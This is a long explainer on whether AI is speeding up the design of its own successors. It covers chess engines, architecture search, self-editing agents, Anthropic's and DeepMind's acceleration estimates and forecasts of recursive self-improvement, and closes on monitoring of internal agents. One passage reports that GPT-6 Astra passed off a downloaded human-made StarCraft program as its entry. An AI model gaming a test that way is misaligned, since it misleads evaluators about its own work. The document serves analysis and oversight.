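The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the idea depends on implausible assumptions about growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he objects to the strong claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude above ours. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its supporters have offered little more than suggestive considerations.

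Fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Someone looking only at the curve up to 1960 would have had no warning of the slowdown.

Thorstad also points out that good ideas have become harder to find in many fields. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. He argues that the decline comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines will not stop it. A small decline in productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement, and a single bottleneck can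 slow the whole process.

Thorstad is probably right that machines would also use up the easy ideas first. But a better AI researcher adds to the supply of research, whereas a new drug doesn't discover other drugs. Suppose that each generation makes research 10 per cent less productive but increases the amount of it by 50 per cent. After 20 generations, productivity has fallen to about 12 per cent of its original level, while the amount of research has risen about 3,300-fold. Progress is then about 400 times as fast as at the start. If the amount of research rises by only 5 per cent each time, progress slows from the first generation. Whether progress speeds up therefore depends on both the decline Thorstad describes and the growth in research.

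Since 2022, researchers have partly met his demand for evidence by trying to measure the quantities involved. Many of their estimates fall close to the threshold, which makes an explosion hard to dismiss as extraordinary but is far from the strong support he asked for. The estimates also describe research at roughly today's level of ability, and Ord shows that no measurement over a limited range can prove whether growth will keep accelerating.

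The supporters don't expect the growth to last forever either. Eth and Davidson accept that the return on research must eventually fall to zero, because any fixed set of chips can do only so much, but they doubt that this limit is close to human ability. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up and learning a profession, and the largest AI models of early 2025 used almost 100 times as many in training. If that is right, AI could become much more efficient just by learning as well as people do. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, though, and the comparison doesn't show that anyone can find a way to achieve this improvement.

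Thorstad's strongest points concern growth over many orders of magnitude, but much less growth could make human-designed AI obsolete. If machines improved AI software thirtyfold in a year and then found no further improvements, that could be enough, even though Thorstad would still be right to doubt the singularity hypothesis.

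## Have machine-made AI designs replaced human-made ones anywhere?

Machine-made designs have already replaced human-made ones in some parts of AI systems. Making a particular human design obsolete takes much less than a thirtyfold improvement. The machine-made version only has to do the same job better, at a price that makes switching worthwhile. Chess programs provide the clearest record, because anyone can play the old version against the new one.

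### Chess

In 2016 the best chess programs relied on knowledge that people had written down. Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, won that year's main computer championship. It judged a position by adding up features its developers had chosen, such as the value of each piece, the safety of the king and the arrangement of the pawns, using weights they had tuned partly by hand. It looked ahead with alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that provably cannot affect the choice of move. Other hand-written rules determined which lines it searched further.

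Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, replaced these features and rules with a neural network and a general-purpose search. Their program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules of the game and played random moves at first. It played against itself, and training adjusted the network to predict which moves the search would favour and who would win. With 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating the games, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The same program also learned shogi and Go. In Go, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, nobody had found hand-written rules that worked well, so learning had little to replace.

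People designed AlphaZero's network, search and training method, so it was human-designed AI. Its success was evidence against hand-written rules for judging positions, but programs did not abandon them at once. AlphaZero's score of 64 out of 100 against Stockfish corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. By early 2020, Stockfish's developers had made their program 150 points stronger than the version that lost, without using a neural network. This doesn't prove that it would have beaten AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released. But it was often competitive with Leela Chess Zero, which Chess for All Ages' *Stockfish NNUE = +90 Elo* (2020) describes as an offshoot of AlphaZero. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists narrow Stockfish wins over Leela in the finals of early 2019 and mid-2020. Leela won two other finals in between.

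A network inside Stockfish itself eventually replaced the hand-written rules. In August 2020 the developers added a small network to judge positions, an idea they took from shogi programs, and kept the alpha-beta search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that this can be fast enough because a typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program recalculates only part of it. In 60,000 test games against the same program with the hand-written rules, the new version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported a larger gain for the finished release. Users could choose either method until 2024, when the developers deleted the hand-written one.

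The rest of Stockfish still mixes human design with machine learning. For version 18, in January 2026, its developers refined the search and put some chess knowledge back in by hand, giving the network extra inputs that show which pieces are under threat. They also trained the network on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. Stockfish won the 2026 championship for the twelfth season in a row.

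In all of this, machines learned to judge positions, but people designed the programs. Recently, AI has begun to do some of the programming too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software to turn a 200 MHz Pentium Pro* describes how Nicholas Carlini had Claude add modern features to Crafty, a chess program from 1996. On a PC from 1995, with ten seconds a move, Crafty's rating rose from 2,400 to 3,000, well above Garry Kasparov's peak of about 2,800. Human programmers had presumably worked out the techniques behind the new features since then.

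In the computer game StarCraft, the human-written program Stardust was still ahead of AI-written ones in October 2026. Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft* reports on a test that gives an AI model one hour to write a program that plays the game. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but neither one's program matched Stardust. An hour is a short time to compete with years of human work, so the result is weak evidence about what the models could eventually do. In a longer version of the test, Astra downloaded Stardust and ran it in place of its own program, which suggests that the human design was not obsolete. The organiser then put Astra's original program back.

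### Searching for architectures

Choosing a network's architecture is closer to what the argument has in mind, because it is one of the main jobs of human AI designers. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network, the controller, to design others. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The controller outputs a description of a new network, one choice at a time. For each layer, it picks the height and width of the filters (small grids of weights that slide across a picture) and the number of filters.
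2. A program builds this network and trains it to recognise objects in small pictures.
3. The program scores the network on 5,000 pictures that it did not train on.
4. Training adjusts the controller to make choices that led to high scores more likely, and the process starts again.

The controller had four options each for the height, width and number of filters, which makes 64 combinations per layer. A 15-layer network could therefore take 64¹⁵ ≈ 10²⁷ forms, not counting the choice of which layers to connect. The search tried 12,800 of them. According to *AutoML* (2019), a survey of the field, the search used 800 graphics chips for 28 days, which would be about 61 years on a single chip.

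The best network from this enormous search misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test pictures, roughly matching the best human designs at this stage. Its error was 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the previous best design of a similar type, but Zoph and Le also list a human design with an error of 3.46 per cent.

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues then cut the computing needed for the search to about a seventh in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017). They searched for one or two small building blocks instead of a whole network, tested them on small pictures, and stacked many copies to make a network for large pictures. The search took 500 chips four days. The resulting network correctly classified 82.7 per cent of images on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. It was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best published human design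 and needed 28 per cent less computing.

A machine-found architecture beat the human-designed ones for a time. But people had fixed its overall layout and listed the 13 operations it could use, choosing ones that were common in earlier human designs. When Zoph and colleagues replaced the controller's choices with random ones from the same list, the results were only slightly worse, so much of the quality must have come from the list.

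Later work raised similar doubts about the rest of the field. In *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of more than a thousand papers, White, Safari and colleagues (2023) note that simple methods such as random search were often competitive with elaborate ones. On one popular set of candidate designs, adjusting the training settings improved results more than changing the architecture did. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, checked a set of papers from leading conferences and found none whose results others could reproduce exactly. Some of the early successes may have owed as much to careful training or a lucky run as to a better design.

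### Why the transformer became the standard

While these searches were running, researchers mostly at Google designed the transformer by hand in 2017. Its main component, attention, updates each token using a weighted average of information from all the others. The transformer was designed for translation, but within a few years it was the standard for language models. It then spread to computer vision, where architecture search had done best.

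Researchers have tried to improve the transformer using automated search. *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022) describes the first attempt, the Evolved Transformer, as finding a better and more efficient structure but using a very large amount of computing to do so. A later search, Primer, found two changes to the human-designed transformer that consistently helped. One squares the output of a simple function inside each layer, and the other adds a small filtering step to the attention mechanism.

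One reason machines did not find the transformer first is that a search can only combine the operations it is given. The 13 operations available were filters, simple ways of summarising neighbouring values, and an option to do nothing. They did not include attention, so the search could not have produced a transformer.

A search that trains thousands of candidates also has to use small ones, and a design that wins at a small size may not win at a large one. Using more compute was a simpler way to make progress than adopting a new design for a small gain. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, or 12 per cent a month. A new architecture that makes training 12 per cent more efficient is worth about a month of that growth, and engineers who adopt it may have to rewrite software they had tuned for the old one.

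Small gains can still be important. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the yearly improvement in the efficiency of AI software to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. A machine that could find such changes with few resources might contribute a great deal without inventing a new kind of network.

The transformer was still widely used in 2026. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, whose code is public, is a transformer that the company's engineers have modified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the full architectures of their best models, so outsiders can't rule out that machines designed some of their parts.

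### Language models that rewrite programs

A language model that writes code can change any line of a program, so it is not limited to a fixed set of options. Google DeepMind used this ability in AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025. People supply a working program and a second program that scores it. Google's Gemini models then propose changes, the scoring program tests each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes.

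Some of the results went into everyday use. Google DeepMind reported that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one of Gemini's kernels (short programs that each carry out one heavy calculation on a chip) 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. An AI model therefore helped to make the training of its successors more efficient, but the gain was small, since it would take 69 such savings in succession to halve the training time.

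In these cases the human-written version fell out of use, at least inside Google. The change was easy because engineers can check that a new kernel gives the right results, measure its speed, and replace the old one without users of the finished model noticing.

Chip designers have had similar results in simulation. *ArchAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that designs rules for which data a processor should keep in its fastest memory. On one set of tests, it took two days to find a rule that let the processor complete 5.3 per cent more instructions per clock cycle than the best earlier rule. On another set, it took 18 days to gain 0.9 per cent. Its developers estimate that it made these gains three to five times faster than people would have. They also want faster and more realistic simulators. Existing chips will keep the older rules regardless of the simulation results.

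### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, comes closer to step 4 of the argument, in which each machine designs a better successor. It is named after an older proposal for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful, but it tries each change and measures the result instead.

*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. The first agent consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a small amount of code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent reviews its record on a programming test, proposes an improvement to its own code, and implements it. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive, and any agent in the archive may become the parent of a later one.

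After 80 rounds, the best agent could fix 50 per cent of the real software faults in a test called SWE-bench Verified, up from 20 per cent. On a second test, which covered several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had added features such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, trying again when a fix turned out to be empty, and writing several fixes and choosing the best.

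The researchers who built it also ran versions with one part removed:

| Version | Faults fixed after the search |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 50% |
| Agents improve, but the one designing them stays the same | 39% |
| No archive of earlier agents to return to | 23% |

In the second row, a designer that never improved still raised the score by 19 points, from 20 to 39 per cent. Letting the designers improve as well added another 11 points. This is some evidence that better agents made better successors, but most of the gain did not depend on the designers improving.

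The machine-made agent did not clearly surpass human-made ones either. In 2024 Anthropic reported that the same model fixed 49 per cent of the faults using a simple set of tools written by its engineers. The two tests were not identical, but the Darwin Gödel Machine seems to have improved a weak agent until it was about as good as one that human engineers had already built.

### Automated experiments on training

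In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a small program called autoresearch, which applies the same idea to training. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes the loop. An agent edits the file that defines and trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes on one chip, and reads a score for how well the model predicts text it has not seen. It then keeps the change or undoes it. The agent can run at most 288 experiments a day. It may alter the architecture, the learning method or anything else in the file, so it has far more freedom than Zoph and Le's controller had. But a change that helps a model learn quickly in the first five minutes may not help it over weeks.

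In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar, 2026), a single agent ran about a hundred experiments on an image-recognition network. Its design performed very well for its size on small tests. On ImageNet, it was usable but fell short of the best.

The most impressive result of this type came in October 2026, when Liu, An and colleagues had 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra look for a better form of linear attention (*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*). Ordinary attention keeps information about every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory and computation for long texts. Linear attention compresses that information into a fixed-size memory, so the main design problem is what to store and how to correct it. The search started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human design.

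Each agent had a background in a different field, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes on its own experiments. In each of 80 rounds, one agent proposed a change, two others reviewed it, and another wrote the code if it passed. The team trained and tested 63 designs. The best, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second, simpler memory that holds general context. When the model's prediction is wrong, it updates the new memory first, then updates the original to correct the remaining error. One agent had tried the opposite order, which made some results worse, and another concluded from this that the new memory should go first.

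The search used models with 150 million weights. Liu and colleagues then trained larger versions, with 1.3 billion, to see whether the advantage would last:

| Test | Human design, small | Machine design, small | Human design, larger | Machine design, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next word in Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
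| Finding facts planted in a text | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Finding information in real documents | – | – | 32.52% | 33.41% |

The machine's design did better in every comparison at the larger size, with almost exactly the same amount of training. This is good evidence that AI agents can now improve on recent human work in a specialised area of architecture design. But its advantage in finding planted facts shrank from four points at the smaller size to less than half a point, while it went from slightly behind to ahead on common-sense questions. The results at the smaller size were a good guide to whether the design would be better, but not to which tasks it would be better at. V4 Pro has about 1,200 times as many weights as the larger model, and it is too early to know whether any company will use the new design at that size.

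### Do learned designs always win in the end?

The AI researcher Jeff Clune had predicted that machines would take over this kind of work, arguing in *AI-GAs* (2019) that learned parts of AI systems eventually replace hand-designed ones. Researchers usually begin by trying to write the whole system. When that proves too hard, they write some of the components and let the machine learn how to combine them. With enough data and compute, the machine can learn the components too, and the result is usually better. Computer vision, also one of Sutton's examples, went through all these stages, and fully learned systems took over from about 2012.

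Clune expected the same to happen to the methods of AI research. He called a system that learns its own architecture, learning algorithm and training tasks an "AI-generating algorithm", and thought it might produce general AI from a simple start, as evolution produced people. He thought this approach was more likely to succeed first than designing the parts by hand, but he was very unsure.

The evidence since then is mixed. Stockfish's way of judging positions followed the pattern closely, moving from hand-written features with tuned weights to a neural network, but people were still improving its search by hand in 2026. One of Clune's examples, a machine-found architecture, held the ImageNet record in 2019, but the transformer, which people designed, later became common in computer vision too. This doesn't refute Clune, who wrote only about what happens eventually. It does show that a machine-made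 design can hold a test record without making human designs obsolete.

Machine-found parts have replaced human-designed ones most decisively where the new part is easy to test and can take the old one's place without other changes. Stockfish's developers could compare two ways of judging a position by playing tens of thousands of games, and Google's engineers could test a kernel by timing it. A new architecture is harder to adopt because a company has to train a large model with it to be sure it works, and may also have to change a lot of other software.

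The recent systems, AlphaEvolve and Liu's agents, also differ from the one Clune had in mind, which would start from almost nothing, as evolution did. They use language models trained on a great deal of human research, and they work much as engineers do, by suggesting a change, giving a reason and testing it. Their success is better evidence that machines can do a designer's job than that AI can develop without human knowledge.

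### What people still supplied

In all these cases, people decided what counted as better. In chess the rules settle this, but elsewhere it takes judgement. Liu and colleagues tried a second search that scored designs only on predicting text, much as Karpathy's program does. The winner was much better on one of the two prediction tests, but worse on the other prediction test, on common-sense questions, and at finding planted facts.

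People also set the limits of the search. Liu's agents could change how the memory worked but not the number of layers or their width. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could rewrite their own code, but not the tests or the procedure for choosing which agent to improve next. White and colleagues explain that a small set of options chosen by experts makes good designs easier to find, while a large set takes more searching but leaves room for something new. Some researchers have started to automate this choice, with programs that adjust the set of options as they search.

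How people organised the work also affected the results. When Liu and colleagues took away the agents' different backgrounds, the best design's overall gain was about half as large, and the search stopped making progress after 22 rounds. They appear to have run each version once, so luck may explain part of the difference.

Each recent system also relied on a language model that people had supplied, and none trained that model itself. Eighty rounds of redesign by the Darwin Gödel Machine took Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2025, a few months before that system appeared, Anthropic had reported 62 per cent for its next Sonnet model with only simple tools.

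## Is AI now speeding up the making of its successors?

The companies that make these language models now use them to build the next ones. Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave figures for both engineering (writing the code and running the training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

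### What eight times as much code is worth

The 80 per cent figure shows who wrote the code, which has little to do with speed. An engineer who checks every line of Claude's work might save no time. The eightfold figure is a better sign of acceleration, but Anthropic accepts that it almost certainly overstates the gain, because it counts lines regardless of their value. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes did not bring the next model four years closer.

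Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, still thinks that so much extra code must mean researchers get more than twice as much done. A researcher might spend half the week coding and half on other work, with every project needing the same mixture of the two. If coding became instant, the researcher could finish twice as many projects and would write twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code is too large to fit a rigid limit set by the other work.

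The argument depends on the assumption that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. AI may write longer programs for the same job, and because code now takes less effort to write, people take on projects that were not worth doing before. One commenter on Kwa's note could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

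Anthropic also surveyed its staff in March 2026, and 130 people on its research teams estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the survey as mostly capturing "vibes". In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

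There is good reason to distrust such answers, because software developers' own estimates were unreliable in trials run by METR (2026). Their tasks took 19 per cent longer with the AI of early 2025 than without it. In a later round, AI cut task time by 18 per cent for developers from the first trial and 4 per cent for new recruits, though neither result ruled out zero gain. METR thinks the gain could be much higher among the developers and tasks that dropped out of the trials. The trials also used older models than the ones Anthropic's staff were describing.

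Even a real fourfold gain in researchers' personal output would speed up the next model's development by less than fourfold. By Amdahl's law, if researchers spend half their time waiting for training runs, making the other half of their work four times as fast speeds up the whole job only 1.6-fold.

### From running experiments to leading research

Claude is strongest where a program can score the result, as with the kernels that AlphaEvolve sped up. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

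In a more open-ended project, Anthropic's agents looked for ways to have a weak model supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

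Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, the results do not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. The improvement between models is more informative, although Claude was also the judge.

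In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, with no person involved. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", which means it can do most of a task from start to finish after a general instruction, while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above. No area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

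"Leading" therefore does not include deciding what the company should work on. Although machines do a growing share of the work, each new Claude is still human-designed AI because people make the main choices about it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard way to make these measurements and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky.

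The index also doesn't measure speed. Suppose that its percentages match the share of time each kind of work used to take, and that the 26 per cent now takes no time. If nothing else changed, the whole job would go 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from work in which people are still closely involved.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to look at its internal data to find out whether all this help had changed the pace of progress. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures for training compute, and interviewed about 15 people. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,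 by the blogger thezvi, quotes the assessment's conclusions at length.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

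METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that about 80 per cent of the speed-up now comes from Anthropic's use of AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounted for 0.8 of the increase. Other causes probably contributed substantially to the acceleration in late 2025.

Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

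The figures for Anthropic differ greatly depending on what they measure:

| Measure | Gain |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Staff estimates of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Staff estimates of their own output, October 2026 | 12 times |
| Rise in test scores since October 2025 compared with before | 1.9 times |

The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack among people who used its most capable internal model. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People had answered without much thought, and a company does not speed up as much as its employees do. Only the last row is about how fast the models improve, and its number is the smallest in the table.

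### How far to trust the estimate

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, but he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. The cuts affect the 80 per cent figure most, because the public can see little of the reasoning behind it.

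METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. It was also willing to criticize its host, Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. That report had put the speed-up at less than twofold. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, points out that the company's private figure was 1.97.

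Rodriguez considers Toby Ord's objection the strongest so far. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. In an invented example, an index that had been rising by 10 points a year rises by 20. If 6 of those points came from the larger run, the remaining 14 would be only 1.4 times the old pace. Ord also gets 1.4 from the real scores.

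Later models should help to settle this. They would all lie about the same distance above the old trend line after a single jump, but a faster trend would put each one further above it than the last. METR had three unreleased models, but their training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and that is a short period for telling a single jump from a faster trend. Both can also happen together. Epoch AI found a jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several other curves also fitted the data well, so the exact rate remained uncertain.

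The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not remove. He may be right, but outsiders can't check this. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model separates efficiency from capability, offers more useful support. He went through public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced of it.

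Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. The company may have been slow before and since caught up. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR also warns the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" ones. But test scores can also miss progress. AI's scores in mathematics have not started rising much faster, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

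On this evidence, progress has probably sped up, since even on Ord's reading it is 40 per cent faster than before. The case that its pace has doubled rests more on METR's judgement than on evidence the public can inspect.

### A different answer from Google DeepMind

In October 2026, a few weeks before METR published, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. The Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) takes the details from a safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's working code, nearly the same share as at Anthropic. But agents handled just 11.9 per cent of code changes without human help, up from 7.5 per cent in April, and a person still checked every change before release. People also remained essential for choosing research directions,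 designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

DeepMind based its finding partly on a survey of only 12 senior leaders and specialists. It also has its own index of 92 tests, on which Gemini's score had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That 30 per cent increase matches the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, but it was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. DeepMind's data therefore do not show a speed-up, but they do not rule out a modest one. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

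Others at Google sounded more excited. In the week of the report, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create the next Gemini. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google had released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, in the meantime, so the effect may have grown since October. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measure of it (unwire.hk, 2026, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*). Until Google publishes one, the October report is the better evidence, even though it is older.

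### One speed-up or a chain of them

Suppose a company makes a year's worth of progress every year, and then gives its researchers an assistant that doubles their pace. If the assistant never gets better at research, the company makes two years' progress every year. If each year's progress improves the assistant enough to double the pace again, the company makes two years' progress in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third. The two cases look the same at the end of the first year.

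A loop can also double the pace of progress and then stop accelerating it. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a total of 0.6, which would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast. By the same formula, a total of 0.5 would make it twice as fast. Progress would keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute only if the total were above 1, but a loop that strong would also double the pace at some point.

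METR could not have observed self-sustaining acceleration at Anthropic, because the company's compute was still growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but this does not show that progress would keep accelerating if the company bought no more chips.

Anthropic thinks that the acceleration would compound even if Claude never became good at choosing research problems. Most progress, it argues, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude can do more and more of this. People would spend their time on the few per cent of the work that sets the direction, and each would steer far more research than before. But Amdahl's law also limits this speedup. If setting the direction is 5 per cent of the work and gets no faster, the whole job can speed up at most 20-fold. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck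 if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. The material that Anthropic removed also includes METR's analysis of these bottlenecks.

More data of the same kind would help. The loop is probably weak if the pace settles at about twice the old rate while compute and staff keep growing as they have been, and it is strong or getting stronger if the pace keeps rising. A company could find out sooner by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing what they achieve in a few months. This would directly measure how much each new model adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues had to work that out from staff estimates and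 put it at 9 per cent per index point, below the roughly 15 per cent that the loop needs. A second experiment could hold a team's compute fixed while its models improved, to test whether more AI labour helps without more chips.

Industry-wide figures need particular care, because total growth can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate rose towards tenfold without either company needing to speed up.

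### What researchers expect

Many people close to the work expect machines to take over the whole process soon. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who spoke to the research firm Gladstone AI for an October report expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months, or possibly sooner, if governments did not step in. OpenAI has set a later official target of March 2028 for an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment.

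METR's assessment changed some minds outside the companies. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Greenblatt now admits being seriously wrong, and sees METR's findings as strong evidence that superintelligence will arrive within one or two years. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies will build it within the next year at about one in three.

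These forecasts are about different events. An AI system could train its successor without human help and still be no better at it than the people it replaced. The forecasters have also seen much of the same evidence, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached their conclusions independently.

Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's index, which rose from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. If the trend continues, Claude will lead most of the company's research by the middle of 2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Claude presumably took over the easiest tasks first, so the trend is a poor guide to when machines will do the last few per cent, which matter most for speed.

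### Whether to let it happen

The same evidence has started an argument over whether companies should use AI to build its successors at all. If each model helps finish the next one sooner, developers have less time to check that each one is safe before it starts work on a successor. By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's busiest internal platform at any moment. An automatic monitor did most of the checking at that scale. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, and people reviewed about 50 of the most worrying cases a week.

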